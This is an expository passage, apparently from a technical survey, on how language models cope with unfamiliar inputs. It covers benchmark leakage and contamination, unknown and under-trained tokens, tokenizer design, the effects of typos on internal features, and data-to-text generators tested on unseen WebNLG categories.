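Some apparent instability is due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers given without extra text, and the figures above already exclude it. They also used half of the answers to identify the worst tenth of questions, then measured the drop on the other half. The drop for GPT-4.1 was 23.5 points, so it is not just an effect of selecting unlucky questions.

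The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between different models' changes averaged 0.00, although each model's changes were fairly consistent between the two halves of its answers. A tester therefore could not list the vulnerable questions in advance and use that list as a stratum for every model. To find them, the tester would have to ask each model the same questions many times under both conditions.

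The cancellation isn't always complete. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points on average on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 53.2 points on its worst tenth. Most of the tests used models with their reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Prompting GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the drop in its worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Random web pages also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable, so the problem is not confined to gibberish. This matters for software that feeds a model search results, many of which are irrelevant to the question.

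### Test items leaked into training

Natural Questions contained repeats because its makers split similar questions at random between the training and test sets. Leakage is a more direct route, in which a benchmark's own test items enter the training data. A model can then score well on the leaked items by recall, and the average combines those scores with its scores on the rest.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test for leakage in four base models. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often reproduced other test questions with their correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, together with their reference solutions. One copy kept the misspelling "examble".

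The researchers then recomputed every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base each lost no more than about 1.5 points.

These adjusted scores do not estimate how ERNIE would do on new questions, because it might have answered some leaked items correctly without having seen them. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the researchers detected leakage for 85.4% of the items, and ERNIE's adjusted score was 14.2%. It must have answered about 97% of the remaining 14.6% correctly, almost the same rate as on the leaked items. ERNIE may have been good at these questions anyway, or it may have seen the remaining items too, since the test detects only complete word-for-word matches. Splitting the score by detected leakage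 doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Leakage can also let a model solve tasks whose tests are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks from public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included when that parameter was added to the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, while the best score had risen by only 6 points in the preceding six months. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

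Besides exact copies, training data can contain semantic duplicates of benchmark problems, which pose the same task in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least one semantic duplicate in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

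They then fine-tuned three models on a mixture that included reworded duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, at a rate based on what they had found in Olmo 3's data. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning without duplicates, though for Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the comparison model got worse. So scores can be inflated even on items without duplicates in the training data, if it contains duplicates of other items in the same benchmark. They mostly found no matching gains on related benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that the learning was narrow, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR.

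Leakage may also be uneven within a benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones written by specialists. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates. If this holds generally, a rising average may come mostly from easy items with precedents, while the hard items that could test a model on something new contribute little.

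### What averages are good for

An average over all test items is more stable than the scores for smaller groups of those items. The Hoeffding bound from the previous section gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 points for 1,000 items and about 19 points for a group of 50. An average also takes less work to produce. Lewis and colleagues needed three experts to sort 1,000 questions per dataset, and Zhang and colleagues collected 40 answers to each question, while an ordinary benchmark run collects one.

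Inflated averages can still rank models correctly if leakage raises every model's score by a similar amount. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases. A model that had memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

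This result is limited to models from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. A paraphrase test also misses leakage in models that trained on the paraphrases, although a second check with newly written questions gave a correlation of 0.972. Leakage can be very uneven, as ERNIE's results suggest. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the ranking for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of them fell 17 places once they switched to paraphrases. A reliable overall ranking also may not hold within each stratum. Some WebNLG systems changed places between the seen and unseen categories.

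An average is the right figure for some decisions. If a company's requests have the same mix as the test and every error does equal harm, the system with the highest micro-average will do the least total harm, even if all its errors fall in one stratum. Both conditions need checking, because an error about a drug dose usually does more harm than one about a film, and Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that few benchmarks come with evidence that high scores correspond to good performance on real tasks.

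Users whose mix of inputs differs from the test's can weight each group's score by its share of their own inputs. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a leaderboard where users can set their own priorities and compare many models by them. For this to work, the test must include the groups of inputs they care about, with a separate score for each.

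## What vocabularies and internal activity reveal about unfamiliar words

Scoring groups of inputs separately helps only if testers know which groups to look at. For unfamiliar words, the vocabulary is a good place to start because it is a finite list that anyone with a copy of the model can read. With early systems, testers could prove from the list alone that the model could not represent a word.

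### The unknown token

A word-level model uses whole words as tokens. Before training, its developers count how often each word appears in the training text, keep perhaps the 30,000 most frequent, and replace every other word with the unknown token, UNK. The same replacement applies to every input the model later receives.

Suppose the vocabulary contains "engineer" and "repaired" but lacks "theodolite" and "harmonium". The sentences "The engineer repaired the theodolite" and "The engineer repaired the harmonium" then both reach the model as

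The engineer repaired the UNK.

The model's predictions depend only on the tokens it receives, so it has to give both sentences the same translation probabilities. If the two sentences are equally common and need different translations, no model of any size can get more than half of them right on average. The verb still suggests that UNK is something people repair, but the model has no other information about the word.

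UNK causes a different problem in the output. In the training text, UNK also occurs as the next word to predict. For example, "The engineer repaired the" might be followed by "car" 6% of the time, by "roof" 5% of the time, and by each of 2,000 rare words 0.01% of the time, which adds up to 20% for the rare words. Since all of them have been replaced with UNK, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives UNK a probability of 20%. If no other word exceeds 6%, software that picks the most likely token will print "The engineer repaired the UNK", even though each rare word was unlikely on its own.

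Even a vocabulary that covers nearly all running text leaves many sentences with at least one unknown word (UNK). If it covers 98% of the words, and unknown words fall independently, a 20-word sentence has no UNK with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about a third of such sentences would contain at least one. Rare words tend to cluster in the same texts, so the real share would be somewhat lower.

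In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues measured part of the loss in quality that UNK caused in English-to-French translation. Their system kept track of which English word each UNK stood for. A second program then replaced the UNK with that word's dictionary translation or, if there was none, with the word itself. This raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by up to 2.8 points. In the same year Sébastien Jean and colleagues found a way to train with a much larger output vocabulary. That made UNK rarer, but the vocabulary still didn't include names coined after it was compiled.

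### Placeholders and copying

Programs that turn data into text had the same trouble with names. Their developers often dealt with it by delexicalisation, which replaces values such as names with placeholders, as in the WebNLG baseline. A training sentence about a restaurant called Green Man then begins "X-name is a french restaurant", and the software puts the real values back after generation. The model therefore receives even a new restaurant's name as X-name, a token that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

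This works only if the software can find the value in the training text. *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation* (Zhou and Lampouras, 2021) gives an example in which the data contain "t.s. thakur" but the sentence has "t s thakur". An exact search misses the match, so the name stays in the training sentence as ordinary words.

Putting values back can also break the grammar. If the model writes "there are 2 X that have free parking" and X stands for "guesthouse", the result needs a plural. Russian needs such changes far more often, because the form of a noun depends on its role in the sentence. Zhou and Lampouras trained a second model to adjust each value to its sentence, letter by letter. It changed 20% of the values in English and 66% in Russian. Some changes were harmful, such as turning "atatürk monument" into "atat erk monument", and the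 system did better on unseen English categories without the second model.

Delexicalisation has even more trouble with new kinds of fact. If placeholders are named after properties, a property missing from the training data will have a placeholder the model has never seen. Numbered placeholders such as X1 and X2 avoid this, but the software then has to work out which value belongs to which number. Zhou and Lampouras put the input facts in a fixed order and rely on the model to learn to follow it.

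Copying leaves the names in the input and lets the model carry them over. In a common version, the model computes a weight for each input word, with the weights adding up to one, and a number g between zero and one. The probability that the next word is w is then

p(w) = g · p_vocab(w) + (1 − g) · (total weight on w in the input).

If "Romagnoli" is missing from the vocabulary, p_vocab is zero. But with g = 0.3 and a weight of 0.9 on "Romagnoli" in the input, the model still writes the name with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The model has to learn when to copy, though, and it can copy only words that appear in the input, in exactly the form they have there.

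### Subwords and bytes

Almost all current models represent new words as sequences of smaller pieces. Most use vocabularies built with byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted to translation in 2016. The method starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token.

An example training text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The first four merges are as follows, with ties going to the earlier pair.

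| Merge | New token | Occurrences of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| e + s | es | 9 |
| es + t | est | 9 |
| l + o | lo | 7 |
| lo + w | low | 7 |

The word "lowest" never occurs in this text. Applying the merges in order turns l-o-w-e-s-t into "low" and "est", which both occur in other words in the text. A word-level model would have received the unknown-word token, UNK.

In this case, the pieces of the new word carry its meaning, but those of an unfamiliar surname or drug name may reveal little about it. The remaining difficulties that Zhou and Lampouras list include connecting pieces that are far apart and avoiding non-existent words in the output.

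Subwords alone do not eliminate UNK either. The text above contains no letter "k", so its vocabulary cannot spell "lowkey". Multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model, has the same problem even though its vocabulary consists of subwords from about a hundred languages. It has no tokens for the Ge'ez script, which is used to write Amharic, so Amharic words become UNK. *UNKs Everywhere* (Pfeiffer et al., 2021) studies this and other scripts that such models lack.

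A vocabulary can close this gap by including all 256 possible bytes. Computers store text as bytes, usually in an encoding called UTF-8 that uses one to four of them per character, so such a vocabulary can represent any text. Developers occasionally leave a byte out. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that StarCoder2, an open model for program code, lacked a token for one byte that UTF-8 allows. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, replaced this byte with the marker for the end of a document. The omission has little practical effect, because the byte begins only characters that Unicode has not yet assigned.

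When a tokenizer represents unfamiliar words as bytes, the main remaining problem is length. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) counted tokens per word for 22 Indian languages and English. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS used an average of 1.33 tokens per word in English and 13.01 in Santali, which has its own alphabet. Each Santali token covered 1.03 bytes on average, so the tokenizer was splitting nearly all the text into single bytes. Llama 4 used 9.04 tokens per Santali word and Gemma 3 used 5.16. A user who writes in Santali therefore reaches the model's input limit much sooner and waits longer for an answer.

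It is less clear that splitting words into many tokens makes answers worse. Rana and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters on the same data, one with Llama 4's tokenizer and one with a tokenizer designed for Indian languages. The first averaged 38.8% on Indian-language tests and the second 39.4%. Both models were small and scored close to chance on several of the tests, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

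### Several remedies in one competition

The E2E challenge is a rare side-by-side comparison of these methods. Its organisers asked teams to build systems that describe restaurants from up to eight attributes, such as name, price range and type of food. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) compares 20 main entries and a baseline.

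Thirteen of these systems, including the baseline, were neural networks of the same general type. Eight delexicalised at least the names, three copied, one used subwords and one wrote letter by letter. Some also used reranking, which means they wrote several candidate sentences and marked down any that left out or altered an attribute. Crowd workers judged how many outputs contained all the required information and nothing else. The following ranges group the systems by how they handled words and whether they reranked.

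| | Delexicalised names | Copying, subwords or letters |
|---|---|---|
| With reranking | 62–74% (six systems) | 53–59% (two systems) |
| Without reranking | 26–51% (two systems) | 27–51% (three systems) |

Reranking made a larger difference than placeholders. Among systems that used reranking, those with placeholders did better, but among the rest, the ranges of results with and without placeholders were almost the same. One system that used placeholders but not reranking described a coffee shop rated 3 out of 5 as "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." It got both names right, but it got the type of place wrong and left out the rating, both of which are expressed in familiar words that needed no placeholder.

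Dušek and colleagues conclude that delexicalisation still seems best for such a narrow subject, with copying and letter-by-letter generation as viable alternatives. They caution that the systems differed in several ways at once. The challenge was also an easy test of new words, and other researchers later added many more restaurant names and food types to its data to make the problem more visible. A whole new category is a harder test, and the WebNLG results on new categories show clearer differences between these methods.

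### Tokens that training left out

Subwords and bytes replaced one problem with a smaller one, which is that a vocabulary can contain tokens the model never sees in training. In the example with "lowest", the tokens "es" and "lo" stay in the vocabulary after the later merges. But every "es" in the text has become part of "est", and every "lo" part of "low", so a model trained on this text would never see either token. Land and Bartolo call such tokens untrained, or under-trained if they occur very rarely, and found similar leftovers from merges in real vocabularies. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username TheNitromeFan.

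A word can have its own token even if the model got little or no training on it. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, on a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model, and a string that is frequent in the first collection may be rare in the second. StarCoder2's developers published both collections, so Land and Bartolo could trace several such tokens to their origin. A single document added several long pieces of dummy Latin text to the vocabulary because it repeated that text to illustrate long variable names in Java. Some Swiss German words got tokens because of a list of Wordle solutions in various dialects.

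Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model's training data as well as its vocabulary. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer on the same data they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which uses nearly the same vocabulary but different training data. "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token famous for provoking odd responses, was among the confirmed cases in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI had built the tokenizer.

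### Finding them in the weights

For most models, the number of times each token occurred in training is secret, but the parameters offer some evidence. The prediction error changes a token's input vector, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, only when the token occurs in the input. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. If decay multiplied an otherwise unchanged vector by 0.99999 per step, 500,000 steps would reduce it to about 0.7% of its original length. A very short input vector is therefore a sign that the token rarely or never occurred in training.

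Output vectors, which the model uses to compute the probability of each token, leave a different trace. In the simplest case, each prediction changes the output vector of token j in proportion to

(y_j − p_j)h,

where h is the model's internal vector at that position, p_j is the probability it gave to token j, and y_j is 1 if j really came next and 0 otherwise. For an absent token, y_j is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from h. All absent tokens move in much the same direction as a result. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens that are known to be unused, such as reserved slots, and look for other tokens that point the same way. They use this method for models that share one set of vectors between input and output, and the length of the input vectors for most others.

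Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that repeat the token and should make the model very likely to write it again. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. In OLMo, for which the developers had supplied training counts, the indicators computed from the weights closely followed how often each token had occurred, even among common tokens. Land and Bartolo also prompted OLMo with all the eligible tokens and found 191 that met the criterion. About nine in ten of these were in the most suspicious 2%.

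| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

The confirmed tokens usually made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. For Qwen1.5, 83% of the checked tokens failed, so there were probably more failing tokens below the 2% cut-off. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different counts, so the count does not depend on the vocabulary alone.

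An under-trained token can be worse for a model than UNK. UNK appears constantly in a word-level model's training data, so the model learns what usually surrounds it, whereas an under-trained token appears rarely or never. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of these tokens. The models either replaced the string with something else and then failed to distinguish the two, or fell into repetition. GPT-4o, which has a different tokenizer, also had problem tokens, including a Chinese character that appeared to make it end its answer. Several strings that caused trouble in Claude 2.1 caused none in the Claude 3 models, probably because Anthropic had changed the tokenizer.

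*GlitchMiner* (2024) found that models are also more uncertain after such tokens, spreading probability over more possible continuations. Its search method uses this uncertainty to find new cases, but a user who sees only the finished answer has no sign of it.

### Measurements on models from 2026

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The share of tokens on which a model failed at least one task ranged from 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% for the older Mistral-7B. The share that a model failed to repeat ranged from 6.8% to 9.6%.

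These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, but they do not show that the problem has grown. One wrong repetition counts as a failure here, while Land and Bartolo counted a token only if its probability was below 1% in every prompt. The new tests also do not measure how often a token occurred in training. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70B version on 15,878, although the two share a vocabulary. Some of the smaller model's failures must therefore come from weaker spelling and counting or from other differences between the models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes these failures to tokens appearing too rarely in the pretraining text. That fits OLMo's counts but probably explains only part of these longer lists.

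Tang and colleagues also provide good evidence that the token itself is often the cause. They left the models unchanged and replaced each failing token with other tokens that spell the same text. For about 85% of the failing tokens, the model then passed all three tests. In one example, when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, the model described a fort-building game. It correctly described an icon library when the name had a space in the middle, and also when the researchers kept the original spelling but changed the tokens.

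The effect extended to more practical tasks: answering questions about a name, exact copying, and completing names in program code. Five models averaged 45.2% accuracy on inputs with failing tokens, and the replacements raised this to 67.8%. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the choice of token explains only some of the errors.

A familiar word can also become unfamiliar if the tokenizer splits it in a new way. One failing token in Qwen3.8-27B was "rastructure", an intermediate piece the tokenizer makes when building "Infrastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that creates "rastructure", "Infrastructure" broke into three pieces, and the model failed the tests on that word instead. Deleting the final merge of every failing token repaired 40.7% of them but damaged 6.5% of the tokens that had worked. Because far more tokens had worked than failed, the overall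 failure rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

The evidence for closed models is mostly anecdotal. Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report that GPT-6 repeated a token endlessly and a forum post about "glitch text" from Claude Opus 5. A repetition loop can have other causes, and outsiders cannot inspect either model's weights to check.

Developers can prevent some under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer on text that resembles the model's training data, then checking for such tokens after a small trial run. Rana and colleagues filled the last tenth of their vocabulary with frequent phrases such as "in the morning" instead of increasingly rare word pieces. By Land and Bartolo's measure, this left far fewer under-trained tokens than ordinary byte-pair encoding.

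None of these counts measures how often users run into the problem. A vocabulary lists each token once, however often people use it. If users write text similar to the training data, a token that was almost absent from the data will also be almost absent from their requests. But a programmer whose project contains a variable called "PostalCodesNL" may send one of Land and Bartolo's problem tokens with every request. To find out how common such cases are, a developer would have to run real requests through the tokenizer, count the suspicious tokens and check whether the answers were worse.

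### A small model's first typos

Unfamiliar words can also have detectable effects on a model's internal activity. Suresh and colleagues designed an experiment on machine-written children's stories to isolate one kind of unfamiliar word, the typing error. In a subword model, a typo changes both the letters and how the tokenizer splits the word. Their small eight-layer model used single letters as tokens, which removed the second effect.

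After each layer, the model represents every letter it has read as a vector x of 512 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret directly, so Suresh and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes x using a few items from a long list of features. It computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz,

where W, b and D are learned parameters and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z has 4,096 entries, one per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

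‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. A feature is active if its value is above zero. Researchers often find that particular features respond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

Suresh and colleagues added typos to a growing share of the words in 50 stories that the model had not seen in training. Each altered word had one typo and kept its original length. The number of different active features rose almost in a straight line as the share of words with typos grew. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the sixth layer than for the clean text. The result varied very little across 50 random placements of the typos.

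They call the additional features spurious, arguing that typos lead the model to infer concepts that are not in the text. The count alone does not establish this. A reader who sees "hpuse" may briefly consider "house" and "horse", and some of that extra activity is useful. The autoencoder was also trained only on the model's activity on clean stories, so some of the increase may come from how poorly it describes unfamiliar activity.

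The same kind of typo lowered the scores of larger models on MMLU. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning suggested it had detected the typos. The losses were somewhat smaller on a version of the benchmark designed to exclude leaked questions, so part of the drop may come from models no longer recognising questions they had memorised.

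GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points at a typo rate of 5% and only another 6 by the time the rate reached 75%. The number of active features in the small model grew steadily over the same range. If larger models behave similarly, the number of extra active features would poorly predict how many answers will be wrong.

A better test of cause is to change the internal activity and see whether the answers improve. Suresh and colleagues did this with another kind of noisy text, passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its features on the noisy passages became more like those on clean copies. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on noisy passages and from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean ones, so the gap narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something that helps with any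 passage rather than from repairing the damage that unfamiliar words do.

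## Text generators tested on categories they were not trained on

A text generator that can spell every new name may still fail on a new topic, because it also has to put unfamiliar relations into words. The 2017 WebNLG challenge tested this by drawing half of its test data from five categories absent from the training data: athletes, artists, politicians, means of transport and celestial bodies. In that half, 841 of the 898 values were new, as were most of the relations and nearly all of the subjects.

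In the half with familiar categories, all 188 properties, all but 22 of the 1,033 values and all but one of the 343 subjects had occurred in the training or development data. A high score on this half is therefore weak evidence that a generator can handle new names, let alone new categories.

New properties are probably the hardest part of an unseen category, because a system can copy a name from the input but has to find words for a property. In examples from Gardent and colleagues, "title" becomes "served as" and "country" becomes "is in".

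### A ranking that reversed

Six teams entered eight systems. The organisers added their baseline and scored the outputs mainly with BLEU. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of sequences in a system's output that also occur in human-written reference texts. It then combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the references.

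| System | How it handled names and properties | Seen categories | Unseen categories | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Neural network with subwords | 60.59 | 10.53 | 31.06 |
| Melbourne | Neural network with placeholders for entities | 54.52 | 33.27 | 45.13 |
| Baseline | Neural network with placeholders named after categories and properties | 52.39 | 6.13 | 33.24 |
| UPF-FORGE | Hand-written templates | 40.88 | 35.70 | 38.65 |

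ADAPT ranked first on the seen categories, but it was among the worst systems on the unseen ones, where it ranked seventh. It ranked eighth overall. UPF-FORGE, from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, ranked eighth on the seen categories and first on the unseen ones.

UPF-FORGE's developers wrote a template for every property in both the training and the evaluation data, so its first place reflects human work on the new categories, not something the system learned. This makes it a useful control. Its score still fell by about 5 points, which suggests that the texts for the unseen categories were somewhat harder to match. This added difficulty can explain only a small part of ADAPT's 50-point drop.

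Placeholders alone did not prevent the drop in scores on unseen categories. The baseline named its placeholders after properties, so new properties produced new placeholders. Melbourne's system gave each entity an identifier and, where possible, added its general type from DBpedia, the database behind WebNLG. Its score on unseen categories was 61% of its score on seen ones, compared with 12% for the baseline. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the type information may not explain the whole gap.

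BLEU pools the word sequences from all outputs before it computes any shares, so the weighted-average formula for accuracy does not apply. The two halves of the test are about the same size, and ADAPT's scores on them average 35.56, but its overall score was 31.06. Suppose a system writes 100 words for the seen half, of which 60 match, and 200 for the unseen half, of which 20 match. The shares are 60% and 10%, with a mean of 35%, but the pooled share is 80/300, or about 27%.

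ADAPT probably wrote too much about the unseen categories. The organisers also computed the translation edit rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn an output into a reference, divided by the reference's length. ADAPT's rate on unseen categories was 1.4. An output no longer than its reference needs at most one edit per reference word, so a rate above 1 is possible only if many outputs are longer than their references.

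A third measure, METEOR, also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word. On METEOR, UPF-FORGE ranked joint third on the seen categories and first overall. Its low BLEU score on the seen categories was therefore partly due to using different words from the references, which isn't necessarily an error.

### Unknown words in the output

BLEU measures how much an output differs from the references, but it doesn't identify what went wrong. *Table-to-Text Natural Language Generation with Unseen Schemas* (Liu, Wei and Wang, 2019) includes examples of an ordinary neural network's failures on small Wikipedia tables. Liu, Wei and Wang chose the training tables so that more than 80% of the attribute types in the test were new.

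One test table listed a year, a race winner called Peter Glover, his car and his team, Peter Macrow. Of these categories, only "team" had occurred in training. After training on 200 tables, the network wrote "Peter Glover was UNK UNK Peter Macrow", where UNK is the unknown token. For a table with Ivan Cleary's name, seasons and points, it wrote "722 UNK 722 in 1996-1999". It copied some values correctly but lacked the words to connect them, partly because the only words it could generate without copying were those that occurred more than ten times in its tiny training set.

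Liu and colleagues then built a system that pairs the attributes of a new table with those of a training table to maximize their total similarity, and processes each new attribute as if it were the one it was paired with. For example, it treated "winner" as "rider" and "year" as "season", and wrote "Peter Glover was from team Peter Macrow", which matched the human reference exactly.

Across four training set sizes, the method raised BLEU by an average of 3.7 points when most of the test attributes were new. It also raised BLEU by 3.2 points when the training tables were chosen at random, which made far more of the test attributes familiar. The method therefore improved the generator overall but did little to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attributes.

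### Remembered values in Czech

A wrong name in a fluent sentence gives the reader no warning, unlike an unknown token, which shows that something is missing. In *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation*, Kale and Roy (2020) found a severe case of this problem in Czech, where names change form as they do in Russian. For example, the restaurant name Pivo & Basilico becomes "Pivu & Basilicu" after the Czech word for "in".

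Kale and Roy pretrained two models of the same design on the same 57 million pairs of English and Czech sentences. One learned to translate in both directions. The other learned to fill in missing stretches of the English and Czech texts separately. They then fine-tuned both models on 3,569 examples about restaurants.

On the ordinary test, where most values had also occurred in training, both models scored well. In a sample of 200, human raters found no contradiction with the reference in 97.5% of the translation model's outputs and 90% of the other model's. They rated the two almost equally for fluency, at 4.83 and 4.77 out of 5. However, an automatic check for missing values showed that about a quarter of the other model's outputs left something out.

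Kale and Roy then wrote 100 inputs whose 200 values were all absent from the restaurant training data. The translation model expressed 183 of them, or 91.5%. The other model expressed none and often inserted values from its training data. A customer who asked about a new restaurant might have received a fluent answer about a different one.

Since both models had processed the same sentences, exposure to Czech text can't explain the difference. Translation probably helped because it trains a model to carry names and numbers from the input to the output. Even so, the translation model got 6 of 20 restaurant counts and 4 of 10 types of food wrong. In one answer, it wrote 135 restaurants instead of 15. It got every phone number, postcode and price right. Kale and Roy rated these outputs themselves and checked only whether each value was present, so the figures don't cover other kinds of error.

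### Pretraining and new combinations of facts

Pretrained models also did much better on the WebNLG test. In *Compositional Generalization for Data-to-Text Generation*, Xu, Titov and Lapata (2023) report that Google's T5-base, fine-tuned on the 2017 training data, scored 65.01 on the seen categories and 50.01 on the unseen ones. The gap was 15 points, compared with 21 for Melbourne's system and 50 for ADAPT's. However, the categories missing from T5's fine-tuning data probably appeared in its pretraining data.

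Many of its outputs still contained mistakes. An automatic check for omitted or added information passed 78.3% of the outputs on seen categories and 67.7% on unseen ones.

Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in combinations. In one experiment, they fine-tuned T5 only on inputs with one or two facts and tested it on inputs with up to seven. In another, they kept one training example for each combination of properties, including combinations of up to seven properties. The table gives the results for seen categories.

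| Training inputs | Examples | BLEU | Outputs that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18,101 | 65.01 | 78.3% |
| One for each combination | 2,203 | 58.98 | 78.4% |
| Only those with one or two facts | 7,712 | 52.54 | 43.9% |

The model trained on one or two facts at a time had more than three times as many examples as the model with one example per combination, yet far fewer of its outputs passed. A lack of data therefore cannot explain its failures, which came from having no training examples of longer combinations. The test included inputs with only one or two facts, so the model's results on longer inputs were probably worse than 43.9%.

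The model's main error was leaving facts out. Xu and colleagues picked 30 inputs with at least five facts each and scored the model's outputs from 0 to 2 on several criteria. The model got full marks for grammar but only 0.13 for omissions, where 0 means that more than one fact is missing. Given six facts about the astronaut Buzz Aldrin, it mentioned only where he was born and that he was in the Apollo 11 crew.

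Some outputs also combined facts incorrectly. The input about Attica, Indiana, included the town's population density and its township, and the model attributed the density to the township. In an example that Xu and colleagues selected, the input named the Atatürk monument in Izmir and gave Istanbul as Turkey's largest city. The model wrote that the monument "is located in istanbul". These sentences used only familiar words, and a reader without the input would have no reason to doubt them.

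Their remedy is to split a long input into smaller groups of facts, have T5 write a sentence about each group, and join the sentences. The simplest version decides which properties belong together from the training texts. For properties i and j it computes

γ_ij = n_ij / (n_i + n_j),

where n_ij is how often the two occur in the same sentence, and n_i and n_j are how often each occurs at all. It then looks for the smallest number of groups in which every pair has a γ above a set threshold. A new property has a γ of zero with everything else, so it gets its own sentence.

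This raised the share of outputs that passed the check from 43.9% to 75.0% when the model was trained on one or two facts. But dividing the facts at random raised it to 69.0%, so most of the gain came from asking the model to write about fewer facts at a time. The texts also became more repetitive. A version that learned the groups with a neural network scored 1.1 out of 2 for avoiding repetition, compared with 2.0 for ordinary T5.

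### Real, swapped and invented facts

Newer models pose another problem for this kind of test, because their training data may already contain the facts. A model trained on text about Barack Obama can state his birth year without using the input. The 2024 competition run by GEM, a research initiative on measuring progress in text generation, dealt with this by changing the facts. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*, Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the test.

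They started from two collections of real facts. One was the WebNLG test set from 2020, which they treated as familiar because it had been online for more than three years. The other consisted of new sets of facts about randomly chosen people from Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. They made three versions of each collection:

- The factual version kept the real facts, such as Barack Obama's birth year, 1961.
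- The counterfactual version swapped names and values for others of the same kind, so that Lady Gaga was born in 1961.
- The fictional version used names and values that a language model had made up, such as a Wonyer Lator born in 4397.

Mille and colleagues drew 180 inputs from each of the six resulting datasets, 30 for each length from two to seven facts. They provided no training data, but the teams could use older WebNLG data.

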